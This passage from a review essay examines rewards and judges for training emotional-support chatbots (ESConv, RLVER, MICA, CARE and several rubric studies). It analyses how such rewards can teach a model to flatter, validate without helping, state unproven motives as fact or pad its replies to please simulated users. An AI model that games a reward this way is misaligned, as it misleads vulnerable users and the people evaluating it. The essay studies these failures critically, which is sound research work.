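The dataset has since grown to 1,300 conversations, according to the page that accompanies it, CoAI Group's *Emotional-Support-Conversation* (2021). The larger version adds topics such as sleep problems, procrastination and trouble with parents, though only 95 conversations are about the new topics. *Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 146 studies of mental health chatbots, treats work based on ESConv as its own category.

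Researchers still use the conversations themselves, both as training data and as a sample of real support. *DecoupledESC* (2025) uses 1,040 of them for a first round of training, then trains on pairs of better and worse replies. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) compares artificial counselling dialogues with them, but notes that the supporters were trained peers, not counsellors. However, the human replies are no longer a high standard to imitate. In *FiSMiness*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2025) had people rate replies for how satisfied a seeker would be. The original supporters averaged 3.3, GPT-4o averaged 3.5, and a much smaller model trained on ESConv with a new method averaged 3.9.

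The seekers' own ratings have been harder to reuse, because a new model's conversations have no ESConv seeker to rate them. Kim and colleagues tried to predict the final intensity from the transcript. Their best predictor, GPT-4o-mini, gave the exact rating 46.6% of the time, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.345 with the real ratings. Answering "2" for every conversation would have been right 43.5% of the time, with a smaller average squared error. These models can evidently infer little from seekers' words about the rating they will choose.

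Software that measures how positive a message sounds can make a polite goodbye look like a better outcome than a real decision to change. Kim and colleagues found that one such program gave a perfunctory "Thank you" a score of 0.758, but gave only 0.583 to a message in which a seeker admitted that things would be hard and committed to changing them.

Kim and colleagues still used their intensity predictor to compare chatbots. Predicted distress was 1.75 for their own model and lowest, at 1.53, for a model that wrote about 73 words per turn, while most of the others wrote 20 to 25. They advise caution about that result because they had checked the predictor only on ESConv's shorter messages. If the predictor were used as a training reward, a model might mostly learn to write more.

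Many current projects replace the five-point scale with labels from a judge model. In *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026), the model labels the conversation by whether the person feels worse, the same or better, or whether the problem is solved. *Stop Training Against Soft Users* (2026) converts labels of this kind into scores of −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, and counts an average of 0.5 or more as a success. A conversation can therefore count as a success without solving the person's problem, as long as the person seems somewhat better.

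*MINT* (2026) sets a higher standard for supporters. Its judge scores practical help separately from warmth, and marks premature advice down only for its timing. A supporter who only validates would score badly on practical help, but the judge's instructions also give a bare question, such as asking the man why his sister cancelled, only 0.1 to 0.2 out of 1.

### Scoring the validation-only supporter

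A supporter that only validated the seeker's feelings would easily pass ESConv's filters. It would meet three of the four criteria by seeming empathetic, staying on topic and writing more than eight words. The fourth criterion is a fall in the seeker's distress. If distress did not fall, the conversation would go to manual review, where reviewers would take a run of five-star scores as a sign that the seeker had misread the distress scale.

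A model trained on the star scores would probably get excellent ones from the beginning. Human supporters got their lowest average, 4.03, in the opening phase, when they asked most of their questions. That may be because questions don't soothe people, or because feeling better takes time whatever the supporter does. If questions lower the scores, the model could score higher by skipping them. Because seekers score every second message, even brief annoyance at a question would lower the model's scores.

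The change in intensity compares only the ratings at the beginning and end of the chat, so a question that irritates the man for two minutes doesn't lower the score if he finishes calmer. That would make it a safer reward than the stars, provided that real seekers gave the ratings and nobody revised them to match the stars. But a model would gain nothing by asking the question if agreement calms the man just as well. And the person with the drinking friend, who left feeling better, would have given the same ratings whether or not breaking off contact was a good idea.

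## RLVER and the simulated user's mood as a reward

Reinforcement learning needs scores for thousands of new conversations, which ESConv's seekers can't provide because they chatted before the model existed. Researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent instead had a language model play the seeker and score the seeker's mood. In *RLVER* (reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards), Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used that score as the reward for training a small model in emotional support. Their simulated user comes from SAGE, a test of supportive conversation that Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*.

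### How the simulated user arrives at a score

Before each conversation, a language model writes a profile of the simulated user. It turns a few character traits and sample sentences into a persona with a name, a job, hobbies and a way of speaking. It then writes a background covering what happened, who is in conflict with whom and what the person has already tried. The simulated user's goal is to have a heart-to-heart talk, but it also has a hidden intention that it must act on without revealing. The profile lists which kinds of reply will raise or lower this person's emotion, in line with the hidden intention.

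After each reply, the simulated user works through five steps:

1. It describes what the supporter is trying to express.
2. It decides whether this fits its goal and hidden intention.
3. It describes what is going through the character's mind.
4. It describes how the character feels about the reply.
5. It gives a change in emotion between −10 and 10.

The program adds this change to an emotion score that runs from 0 to 100. A second prompt then writes the user's next message in a tone that suits the new score. The simulated user says thank you and goodbye if the score reaches 100, and leaves the conversation if it falls very low. The reward is the final score divided by 100, so a conversation that ends at 70 gets 0.7.

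In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user with a score of 40 said they went to a lot of events but felt something was missing. GPT-4o suggested that they might be looking for a deeper connection and asked what was missing, which raised the score to 50. OpenAI's o3 listed four kinds of "gap" and then some general exercises, which raised the score to 45. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the feeling to a missing link in its own knowledge, and the score fell to 30.

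The word "emotion" is a little misleading here, because the scoring prompt defines it as how much the character enjoys the conversation and is engaged in it. The score is therefore closer to ESConv's star ratings than to its distress rating. The man whose sister cancelled her visit could enjoy complaining about her and end the conversation just as angry.

### What "verifiable" means

The term comes from training on mathematics and code, where a program can check an answer against a known solution or run it through tests, and the result does not depend on the model's own assessment.

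Wang and colleagues call their reward verifiable because the score follows from reasoning that the simulator writes out, based on the persona, the conversation and the user's goals. A researcher who sees a strange score can look up the reason for it, which is not possible with reward models that give only a number. No person confirms the score, however, so a researcher can check that the supporter's praise pleased the simulated user but not whether it would have pleased a real person.

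### Training and results

Wang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with no special training in emotional support. They wrote 500 scenarios for training and 100 for testing, and DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both. Each conversation had at most 10 turns, though an appendix gives the limit as eight. They told Qwen that it was chatting with a friend and that its aim was to improve the friend's mood or become closer to them.

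RLVER compares two training algorithms, GRPO and PPO. GRPO is the group-comparison method described earlier, and PPO limits how far each update can move the model. RLVER tests each algorithm with and without requiring the model to write out its thinking before replying.

The best version, PPO with thinking, raised the score on SAGE's Sentient Benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 79.9 scored by GPT-4o, a much larger model. The other three versions scored between 61.7 and 72.0. With the best version, the share of conversations in which the simulated user's mood reached 100 rose from 2% to 42%, and the share that ended below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. This version lost little of its mathematical ability. Its score in casual conversation improved less, from 37.8 to 62.1, compared with 83.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

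The test scenarios were new, but the simulator and the kinds of user were the same as in training. A model that had learned which replies DeepSeek-V3 scores highly would do well whether or not people prefer the same replies. Wang and colleagues checked one possible shortcut, writing longer replies, and concluded that length didn't explain the gains. That is evidence against padding, but it doesn't rule out flattery, since short replies can also flatter.

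### Real empathy or more validation?

To see how the model's behaviour had changed, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 label the strategies in its replies. Praise and what they call deep empathy both became more common, with deep empathy rising more than eightfold in the best version. Advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare in every version.

A language model also rated the model at each stage of training on a scale from −5 (solutions) to +5 (empathy). The original model started at about −4.5, and the best version reached +4.08. If the paper gives the original model's two coordinates in the other order, its starting score was about −3.3.

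Wang and colleagues conclude that genuine empathy replaced shallow solutions. Their best evidence is that the little advice the model still gave worked better. Early in training, advice lowered the simulated user's emotion score by about 4 points on average. By the end, advice from the best version raised the score. The model seems to have learned when advice was welcome, which a supporter that only validates would have no reason to learn. A judge model also gave the trained versions higher marks for all five abilities it rated, including offering solutions, but its criteria were so lenient that a suggestion to make a cup of tea could earn four points out of five.

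One would also expect these results if the model had learned to comfort and agree, and the simulated user had rewarded this as much as real help. The axis prompt defines the top end as putting emotional validation first and the bottom end as putting practical solutions first, so a model that stopped helping and only validated would also move up the axis.

"Deep empathy" is similarly broad. It includes agreeing with the user's view, as in the sample line "If it were me, I would probably explode on the spot!" None of the five reported categories covers questions, so the results wouldn't show whether the model had learned to ask the man why his sister cancelled.

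One of the printed conversations illustrates the problem. The user's boss had cut them off in a meeting and said their idea lacked depth. The trained model told them that this was unfair, that ignoring their view was a loss for everyone, and that speaking up was a form of leadership. When the user asked what to do, it suggested talking to the boss, but it never asked what the idea was. The version trained without a thinking step offered to help write up and improve the idea, and the user answered that hearing someone say they believed in them would feel even better. The simulated user's hidden intention was to get praise and support, so this reply followed its script.

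Wang and colleagues used eight hidden intentions:

| What the simulated user secretly wants | Training scenarios | Could a validation-only supporter provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that they were not at fault | 66 | Yes |
| Deep empathy with their feelings | 64 | Probably |
| Someone to listen while they vent | 63 | Yes |
| Sincere praise for what they did | 57 | Probably |
| Help to reflect on themselves and grow | 66 | No |
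| A critical analysis of the problem | 66 | No |
| An analysis of why other people acted as they did | 60 | No |
| Advice that solves the difficulty | 58 | No |

The intention in the first row rewards endorsement directly. If the man with the cancelled visit had this intention, asking whether his sister gave a reason would probably lower his score, and calling her selfish would raise it. If he instead wanted to understand why other people acted as they did, the same question would raise his score. RLVER may well teach a model to notice which of these he wants, as a good supporter should, but whether he was at fault doesn't depend on what he wants to hear.

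The table also gives some support to Wang and colleagues' reading. Half of the training users want something that validation can't provide. If those users left dissatisfied and the other half left delighted, a supporter that only validated would average about 50, well below 79.2. So either the model learned to do more than validate, or some simulated users accepted comfort when they were supposed to want something else. The second is plausible because Wang and colleagues write that their standard user may respond well to general encouragement that doesn't address its goal.

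An inexpensive experiment would test how well the benchmark measures help. Researchers could instruct a model only to comfort and agree, run it through the 100 test scenarios, and report its score for each hidden intention. If it scored in the seventies, the benchmark would be a poor measure of help. They could also write scenarios in which the simulated user is wrong about something, such as the sister's motive, and check whether the user has considered another explanation by the end. To find out whether the training helps people, they would need to randomly assign people with real quarrels to the original or the trained model and ask them later what happened.

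### A stricter simulated user

Wang and colleagues also built a more demanding user, which responds well only when the supporter addresses its goal and which reveals less about what that goal is. It reacted positively to 33.1% of a set of supportive replies, compared with 52.4% for the standard user. One might expect it to train better supporters, since general encouragement no longer earns much. With PPO, it trained worse ones:

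| Benchmark score after PPO training | Trained with the standard user | Trained with the strict user |
|---|---|---|
| With thinking, standard test | 79.2 | 66.4 |
| With thinking, strict test | 59.6 | 44.7 |
| Without thinking, standard test | 61.7 | 19.8 |
| Without thinking, strict test | 47.7 | 25.9 |

The likely reason is that a weak model almost never pleases the strict user, so it gets too little feedback to learn what works. Wang and colleagues give much the same explanation, adding that most conversations with the strict user never got far enough for advice to be appropriate, and the thinking model became worse at offering solutions. A stricter reward may still work for a model that starts out more capable or has first trained with an easier user.

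The strict test also gives some evidence of what the standard training taught. The best model scored about 20 points lower on it, perhaps because general encouragement stopped working or because the user gave fewer hints. But its score of 59.6 was still far above the original model's 13.3 on the easier test. So the training probably taught more than general encouragement, although some of the goals the model had to address were still praise and agreement.

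### Does the score track how people feel?

For evidence that the emotion score is psychologically realistic, Wang and colleagues rely on the SAGE paper, in which Zhang and colleagues report that the score correlates at 0.82 with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory. This is an established questionnaire that measures how understanding, caring and honest a helper is. Clients normally answer it about their counsellor, but here DeepSeek-V3 answered a 12-item version by reading the simulated user's inner thoughts, which it had written itself while scoring the replies. The correlation shows that the model's scores are consistent with the thoughts it wrote, which would be true even if both were wrong about people.

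A second correlation, of 0.79, has the same weakness, because DeepSeek-V3 rated the conversations for natural flow, attentiveness and depth of connection using criteria that another language model had written.

In the one check that involved people, four annotators read 100 moments from conversations and judged whether the user's emotion should rise or fall. The simulator matched their judgments 85.3% of the time on average, while the annotators agreed with each other 78.5% of the time. This is decent evidence that the simulator plays its characters sensibly. But the annotators had the same information as the simulator, including the hidden intention and the list of replies the character would like, and they judged only the direction of a scripted character's reaction. None of these checks involved a person who had received support, so they can't show that a higher score means someone felt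 better, let alone that they were better off a week later.

Scores also depend on which model simulates the user. Across the models tested, the average was 46.5 with DeepSeek-V3 as the user and 64.8 with GPT-4o. In individual conversations, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o rewarded surface reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!", while DeepSeek-V3 marked down comfort that didn't engage with the causes of the problem. Both simulators ranked the models similarly, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94, so the choice of simulator matters less for comparing existing models than for training new ones, because a model trained with a simulator that rewards empty reassurance will learn to give it.

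### Asking whether the problem is solved

Other researchers base the reward on a judge model's rating of whether the person's problem is solved, instead of on the user's mood. They call this judge a critic. PPDPP, a 2024 system by Yang Deng and colleagues, used simulated users and rewards of this kind to train a small planner that chooses the next support strategy. *DialogXpert* (Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues, 2025) builds on PPDPP. At each turn, a language model proposes four of ESConv's eight strategies, and a small network picks the one with the highest predicted reward. The critic then uses the same four labels as the ESConv projects described earlier, scoring "better" as 0.5 and "solved" as 1.

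Solving a problem is a better target than a pleasant mood, and a supporter that only validated feelings should rarely achieve it. But the critic can judge success only from the conversation, and in DialogXpert the same language model plays the supporter, the person seeking help and the critic. With its best language model, DialogXpert succeeded in 98.8% of test cases drawn from ESConv, in an average of 2.3 turns, compared with 84.6% in 4.6 turns for PPDPP. ESConv's human pairs exchanged about 30 messages, and it is hard to believe that two or three replies could resolve a break-up or a looming job loss. Rakib and colleagues acknowledge that the critic sometimes ends these conversations too early.

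The difference was smaller in human judgements than in the critic's scores. When both systems used the same language model, the critic gave DialogXpert a success rate of 96.5%, still about 12 points above PPDPP. Four annotators compared replies from 20 conversations and preferred DialogXpert overall in 51% of judgements and PPDPP in 41%.

The reward also credits a supporter for making someone feel better without solving anything. Training maximises the total reward over the conversation, so eight turns of "better" would earn about 4 points, compared with 1.5 for one turn of "better" followed by "solved". In practice, the critic labels most problems "solved" so quickly that the system has little chance to exploit this.

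### Rewards for progress during the chat

A single score at the end doesn't show which replies helped. A question may annoy someone at first but lead them to a useful insight five messages later. RLFF-ESC, by Ting Yang, Li Chen and Huimin Wang (2025), addresses this problem with what its title calls future-oriented rewards. In *MICA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) cite RLFF-ESC for the point that a reply's value may show only several turns later, and propose a reward for progress at each turn.

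In their method, each simulated user starts with three needs, for cognitive, affective and proactive empathy. These correspond roughly to understanding the situation, sharing the feeling and helping the person move forward. A judge model scores how far each reply meets each need. The unmet needs are coordinates x, y and z, and the distance from full satisfaction is

distance = √(x² + y² + z²)

The reward for a reply is the distance before it minus the distance after it. Suppose the man with the cancelled visit starts with a cognitive need of 3, an affective need of 4 and no proactive need, so his distance is 5. Comfort that fully meets the affective need reduces the distance to 3 and earns 2 points. A supporter can earn the other 3 points only by helping him understand what happened. A supporter who only validates his feelings therefore can't earn the full reward, unless the judge counts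 comfort as understanding. If his profile contained only the affective need, comfort alone would earn the full reward.

These rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so their unweighted total depends only on how the conversation ends, as in RLVER. MICA differs in how it assigns credit to individual replies. Half of a reply's credit depends on its immediate reward. The other half depends on that reward plus all later ones, with a reward's weight falling by 5% for each turn of delay. If a question leads to progress five turns later, that progress counts toward the second half at about 77% of its full weight.

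MICA raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score from 15.7 to 58.2 on EMPA, the test from which Zhang, Sun and colleagues took their simulated users and judge. GRPO, using the same rewards added up over the conversation, reached only 28.2. On two other tests of emotional intelligence, the gains were much smaller, from 54.5 to 55.8 and from 51.5 to 54.2. Replacing the judge with either of two other language models hardly changed the results. That makes it less likely that the model learned one judge's quirks, though all three judges could overrate the same things. The three needs also stay fixed throughout training, unlike the changing rubrics in a method called CARE.

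### Why a longer chat is not a follow-up

Zhang, Sun and colleagues treat the long term as at most 15 turns for the smaller models and 30 for the larger ones. This is long enough for a model to learn that a question can help later in a conversation. But the full reward means that the user's needs for empathy have been met by the end of the chat, and the man could reach that point and still plan to skip his sister's party. In Nils and Rimé's film experiment, the closeness that comfort produced was no longer detectable after two days, and the debriefing trials followed people for months or years. A reward from a single chat can't measure changes that appear after it ends, however well the reward divides credit among the replies.

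Simulating more time wouldn't solve this. A researcher could ask the simulator to continue the story and report how the man feels a week later, but a language model would be making up the events of that week. If the model tended to write that people who feel supported mend their quarrels, the story would end well after the reply that agreed with him. The model would also have to make up the sister's reason for cancelling, and that reason would determine which of the two replies was better.

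## Rubrics that separate comfort from agreement

A judge model that scores only the reply doesn't have to invent a reason why the sister cancelled. It can mark "She clearly did this to get at you" as a guess stated as fact, whatever her reason was. Chi and colleagues built their rubric, a set of written criteria with scoring instructions, to identify sentences like that one. Such a rubric can show which of two equally soothing replies took the man's side, but not whether he was better off a week later.

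### Nine behaviours in three groups

Chi and colleagues worked with a clinical psychologist to list nine things a reply to an upset person might do. The rater scores each behaviour 0 if it is absent. If it is present, the rater compares the reply with sample sentences and scores the strongest instance from 1 to 4. One sentence can count towards several behaviours.

Take two short replies to the man whose sister cancelled. The agreeing reply is "It makes sense that you're angry. She clearly did this to get at you, and that was unfair. You don't have to decide about the party tonight." The questioning reply replaces the middle sentence with "Could she have had another reason for cancelling?" Going by the sample sentences, they would score roughly as follows:

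| Group | Behaviour | What the reply does | Agreeing reply | Questioning reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Emotional validation | Treats the feelings as understandable | 3 | 3 |
| Soothe | Esteem support | Affirms the person's worth or effort | 0 | 0 |
| Soothe | Regulatory containment | Calms the person, or narrows what they must deal with now | 3 | 3 |
| Reframe | Cognitive reappraisal | Offers or invites another explanation | 0 | 2 |
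| Reframe | Psychoeducational framing | Explains the reaction with general psychology, or names a pattern | 0 | 0 |
| Reframe | Moral discordance | Contradicts the person's view of who is to blame | 0 | 0 |
| Endorse | Appraisal endorsement | States an unproven motive or outcome as fact | 3 | 0 |
| Endorse | Moral concordance | Agrees about who is to blame | 2 | 0 |
| Endorse | Emotional amplification | Makes the feelings more intense | 0 | 0 |

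Each group's score is the average of its three behaviours. Both replies get 2.0 for Soothe. The agreeing reply gets 1.67 for Endorse and 0 for Reframe, and the questioning reply gets 0 for Endorse and 0.67 for Reframe. A supporter who only validates would therefore score high on Soothe and Endorse and close to zero on Reframe.

The three groups come from a factor analysis, which finds scores that tend to rise and fall together. Most behaviours fitted into one group. The main exception was moral discordance, which partly grouped with Soothe. This is probably because people often blame themselves, and telling them "You didn't do anything wrong" both contradicts and comforts them. Conversely, a reply that agrees with someone's self-blame counts as moral concordance, although it would hardly feel like support.

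The bottom of the scale is less well designed. A reply that ignores the man's feelings gets 0 for emotional validation, but "You're probably overreacting a bit" is a sample sentence for a score of 1. The instructions for the judge models also include an example reply that only restates the user's view and attributes it to the user, yet they mark appraisal endorsement as present with a strength of 1. Some of the endorsement that Chi and colleagues counted may therefore be very mild or not endorsement at all.

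### What the replies contained

The Reddit posts in Chi and colleagues' first study came from two communities for venting and two for advice. The judge models were Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, and the analysis used the 8,930 GPT-5.6 Luna replies that both had scored.

Each reframing behaviour appeared in 68 to 85% of replies, and each endorsing behaviour in 19 to 40%. Replies in the friend and therapist roles were more soothing than the default, but only the friend role raised endorsement. Reply length doesn't explain the difference in endorsement. When Chi and colleagues adjusted for length, the endorsement gap between friend and therapist grew from about 0.31 to 0.43 standard deviations, and the difference in soothing was no longer reliable.

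Friend replies were 13 percentage points more likely than therapist replies to state a motive or outcome as fact and 7 points more likely to agree about blame, but no more likely to intensify the emotion. Software that detects angry or dramatic language would therefore miss most of the difference in endorsement.

People who vented also got more agreement than people who asked for advice, by 0.31 standard deviations, or 0.23 after adjusting for the post's topic, length and negativity. The gap between friend and therapist was also wider for venting. So someone who vents to a chatbot they treat as a friend is the most likely to be told they are right, which might also be how co-rumination between friends starts.

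### Clinically trained raters and lay readers

In the second study, two raters from a university counselling programme scored 60 of the replies without knowing which role had produced them. Chi and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each mark endorsement in 20% of replies at random, they will both say yes to 4% and both say no to 64%, so they will agree on 68% by chance. If raters who read the replies also mark endorsement in 20% each but agree on 80%, their kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.38. Chi and colleagues used a weighted kappa, in which a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts for more than one between 2 and 3.

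Agreement between the two raters was 0.80 for Soothe, 0.69 for Reframe and 0.40 for Endorse. With only 60 replies, the Endorse figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). Each judge model agreed better with the raters' average than the raters did with each other, at 0.63 and 0.65 for Endorse. Chi and colleagues point out that averaging two people removes some of their individual quirks, so these higher figures don't make the models better raters than the humans, but they do suggest that the models' scores reflect much of what the raters have in common.

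The 94 lay readers in the third study used a simplified version of the rubric. Each person read one post and its three replies, and each reply had about three raters. Their majority votes caught 18 of the 30 cases of endorsement, where each case is a single behaviour and one reply can supply up to three. When the trained raters agreed that a behaviour was absent, the lay readers correctly ruled it out 86% of the time for endorsing behaviours but only 59% of the time for soothing ones. They seem to have credited warm-sounding replies with comfort and overlooked the side-taking.

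Readers differed slightly in how helpful they found the friend and therapist replies, but the difference was within the margin that Chi and colleagues had set in advance as too small to matter. A company that chose between the two roles by asking readers which was more helpful would have no reason to prefer the one that endorses less.

Whether it should prefer that role remains open, because Chi and colleagues measured no outcomes for the people who wrote the posts. They also scored only first replies, and a supporter that agrees at first may later ask a good question or agree more firmly with each message. Under the rubric, raters describe what a reply does without judging whether it was right. If a woman writes that her partner hit her, the reply "That was wrong, and you didn't deserve it" gets a high score for moral concordance, but it is also what a decent friend would say. A low Endorse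 score is therefore a good sign only when the user's account is uncertain or one-sided.

### Rubrics that mostly reward warmth

Many other rubrics have no way to record whether a reply endorses the person's view. In *MINT*, the emotional score covers validation, warmth and timing. Validating emotions has the largest weight shown, 0.40. Even a brief reply can score fairly well if it names the feeling. The reply that agrees with the man and the one that questions him would both score well.

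*I Understand How You Feel* (Pang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of how well models validate emotions. A judge model scores each reply on whether it acknowledges feelings, reflects the user's experience accurately, avoids judgement, conveys warmth and keeps to safe boundaries. None of these criteria covers whether the reply questions the user's account. The safety criterion also barely distinguished the models, because every model averaged at least 6.9 out of 7 on it.

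Pang and colleagues treat too much validation as a fault. They asked people whether a validating reply should come next at various points in a conversation, then tested whether models could identify the points where people wanted one. Llama 3.1 8B selected 97% of those points, but people wanted validation at only half of the points it selected. The sample had equal numbers of points where validation was and wasn't wanted, so the model did no better than if it had selected every point. A separate scoring rule for timing could discourage excessive validation, though it still wouldn't distinguish acknowledging a feeling ("you must be furious") from agreeing with a judgment ("she was wrong").

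*ESC-Judge* (2025) uses a more demanding rubric, comparing two supporters on exploration, insight and action, the three stages of Clara Hill's model. This restores the insight stage, which ESConv had replaced with comforting. A supporter who only validates should lose to almost any competent opponent on insight and action. The judge model's choices matched those of two annotators with PhD-level training in 83 to 86% of cases. These figures exclude ties, which are often the hardest cases, and guessing would match about half the time.

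Some rubrics already serve as training signals. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, have a language model play the seeker and a judge model score each reply from 0 to 5. The reward is

(0.1 × empathy + 0.1 × information + 0.1 × naturalness + 0.2 × strategy) / 2.5

A supporter that only validates would score 0.4 out of 1 if it got full marks for empathy and naturalness and none for anything else. It would score 0.8 if the judge also thought that comfort was the right strategy at that point. Half of that 0.8 therefore depends on a judgement about strategy, and the right strategy is far less obvious than whether a reply sounds warm.

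### Do judge models score empathy as reliably as facts?

LLM judges generally do somewhat worse at rating empathy, but the gap depends on what they have to look for. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four judge models with three psychiatrically trained experts. Both groups rated replies to 1,000 mental health conversations on seven qualities. They ranked chatbots very similarly for guidance and informativeness, with consistency scores of 0.85 to 0.95 out of 1. The scores for empathy were almost as high, at 0.84 to 0.91, but much less certain. The highest score, 0.91, could have been anywhere from 0.43 to 0.96.

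The judges also rated empathy 0.6 to 0.8 points higher than the experts did on a five-point scale. This matters a good deal if a company reports the scores unadjusted, but less for training that compares replies to the same message, since adding 0.7 to every score leaves the differences between replies unchanged. The greater problem for training is that Badawi and colleagues calculated consistency from each chatbot's average over many conversations. A reward has to rank individual replies, without averaging to cancel the judge's mistakes.

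Safety and relevance had the lowest consistency, which fell as low as 0.26. Experts gave nearly every chatbot between 4.4 and 5 for safety, so there was little difference for the judges to detect. The four judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old models, and newer ones may do better.

*ES-MemEval* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its judge model agreed well with human raters on factual questions and summaries (kappa above 0.6), but on support dialogue kappa was 0.57 for one system and 0.19 for another. For the second system, the judge and the human raters gave identical scores 86.7% of the time. Kappa was still low because it corrects for chance agreement, and almost all the human scores were near the top, so most of the matches would be expected by chance.

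The best evidence for judge models comes from *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025). Three experts, a group of crowdworkers and three language models rated 200 conversations on 21 questions about empathy and support. The median kappa between the experts and a judge model was 0.60, about the same as between one expert and another (0.58). The crowdworkers matched the experts much less closely. Agreement between the experts and the judge was very high on whether the supporter encouraged the person to say more (0.86), which mostly means spotting questions. It was poor on whether the supporter dismissed the person's emotions (0.17), where the experts also agreed less with one another.

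None of the 21 questions asked whether the supporter agreed with the person's account, and the closest available evidence suggests that judges may not rate such agreement reliably. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and judge ratings of 300 model replies on several traits. The correlation was 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference, presumably the trait closest to endorsement. Chi and colleagues' judges did much better on endorsement, perhaps because they had a definition and a sample sentence for every level. It is easier to judge whether a reply states someone's motive as fact than to rate how deferential it is.

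### Agreement among judges and benefit to the seeker

In Chi and colleagues' study, the two judge models agreed with each other on endorsement (0.75) far more than the two trained raters did (0.40). The models may have applied the rubric more consistently, or they may have made similar mistakes because they learned from similar text, a risk Chi and colleagues acknowledge.

Even perfect agreement with human experts would only show that the judges can tell what is in a reply. *ESC-Skills* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.65 between GPT-5.4 and human raters on the overall quality of support, and concludes that the judge is a reliable proxy for large-scale evaluation. It is a fair proxy for those three raters, but they were reading transcripts, and their scores may have little to do with how the seeker felt. Where Kumar and colleagues had ratings from the people who asked for support, the experts'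 median kappa with those people was just 0.11. Crowdworkers' was 0.33, possibly because crowdworkers and seekers both tend to rate generously. A judge trained to copy experts could therefore be a poor guide to the seeker's experience, even if the experts are right about what was good for the seeker.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, tested a rubric with judge models from five families. The judges ranked chatbots similarly. On ESConv conversations, however, the rubric's scores correlated with the dataset's human ratings at only about 0.40, and at 0.15 on a measure that allows for the many tied ratings. The team attributes the lower figure to the human ratings, which cluster so near the top of the scale that they leave little variation for any rubric to predict.

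The same work shows why it helps to report behaviours separately. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the score for holding back advice fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale, while the average over nine behaviours fell by only 0.32. But evaluators still need a reason to treat a high or low score on one behaviour as good or bad. A supporter that only validates could score very well on holding back advice, because it never gives practical advice beyond going along with what the person already plans.

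To find out whether a rubric predicts benefit, researchers would have to score conversations whose later results they know. A judge model might well have given the Melbourne midwives' debriefing sessions high marks for listening and warmth, and five judges might have agreed, yet the women were no less depressed six months later. To test Chi and colleagues' rubric better, researchers could give people with real quarrels replies that are equally soothing and differ only in whether they endorse the person's side, then follow both groups.

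### CARE and rubrics that change during the conversation

A fixed rubric also can't suit every turn of a conversation. The man may need comfort after his first message and a question about his sister after his fourth, and these call for different weights. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proposes CARE (Context-Adaptive Rubric Evolution), which writes a new rubric at every turn and uses it as the reward.

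CARE uses the same three dimensions as MICA: cognitive, affective and proactive empathy. At each turn, a small language model reads the conversation so far. It gives each dimension a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and writes specific criteria for what a good next reply would do. The supporter model then produces several candidate replies, and a judge model scores each of them on every criterion. The reward is

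reward = (cognitive weight × average cognitive score) + (affective weight × average affective score) + (proactive weight × average proactive score)

In one printed case, a parent blames themselves for their son's withdrawal, and affective empathy has a weight of 0.45. In another, someone has a leaking pipe and a brother who won't help, and affective empathy has a weight of 0.25, while proactive empathy has 0.45. If the judge gave full marks for comfort and none for the rest, a supporter who only validates would score 0.45 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. A supporter can therefore score much higher by doing more than comforting, as long as the judge doesn't count comfort as understanding.

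The model that writes the rubrics learned in two stages. It first imitated about 1,500 rubrics that another language model had written for existing support dialogues. It then trained on 2,800 pairs of replies for which human annotators had chosen the better one, receiving a higher reward when its rubric scored the chosen reply higher. On 166 new pairs, its rubrics scored the chosen reply higher 59% of the time and the other reply higher 29% of the time, with ties in the rest. That is better than before training (49% and 37%), but still a rather weak match with human choices.

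Human preferences also changed what the rubrics emphasised. After the first stage, cognitive empathy had the most weight throughout a conversation. After the second, affective empathy had the most weight until about the eighth turn, and cognitive empathy did from then on. This fits the idea that comfort should come before reframing. But the supporter model's training conversations lasted eight turns, so they ended about when the emphasis would have changed.

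#### Results

Huang and colleagues put CARE's reward into the training procedures of RLVER and MICA, again starting from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They tested the results with three different judge models, and these are the scores for the RLVER version:

| Test and judge model | RLVER's own reward | MICA's own reward | RLVER with CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient Benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.5 | 79.0 | 91.4 |
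| Sentient Benchmark, GPT-5.5 | 65.0 | 82.5 | 96.5 |
| EMPA, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.1 | 52.1 | 95.8 |
| EMPA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.7 | 28.1 | 83.5 |
| EMPA, GPT-5.5 | 19.2 | 25.4 | 38.4 |

CARE came first with every judge. Favouritism within a model family can't fully explain this, because a DeepSeek model supplied the training scores, yet CARE's lead over MICA on EMPA was even larger with Gemini as the judge. The size of the benefit is much less certain, since the lead was 55 points with Gemini and 13 with GPT-5.5.

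Changing the criteria from turn to turn mattered more than changing the weights. On the Sentient Benchmark with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model scored 64.2 when the criteria changed and the weights were equal, compared with 41.6 when the weights changed and the six criteria stayed fixed.

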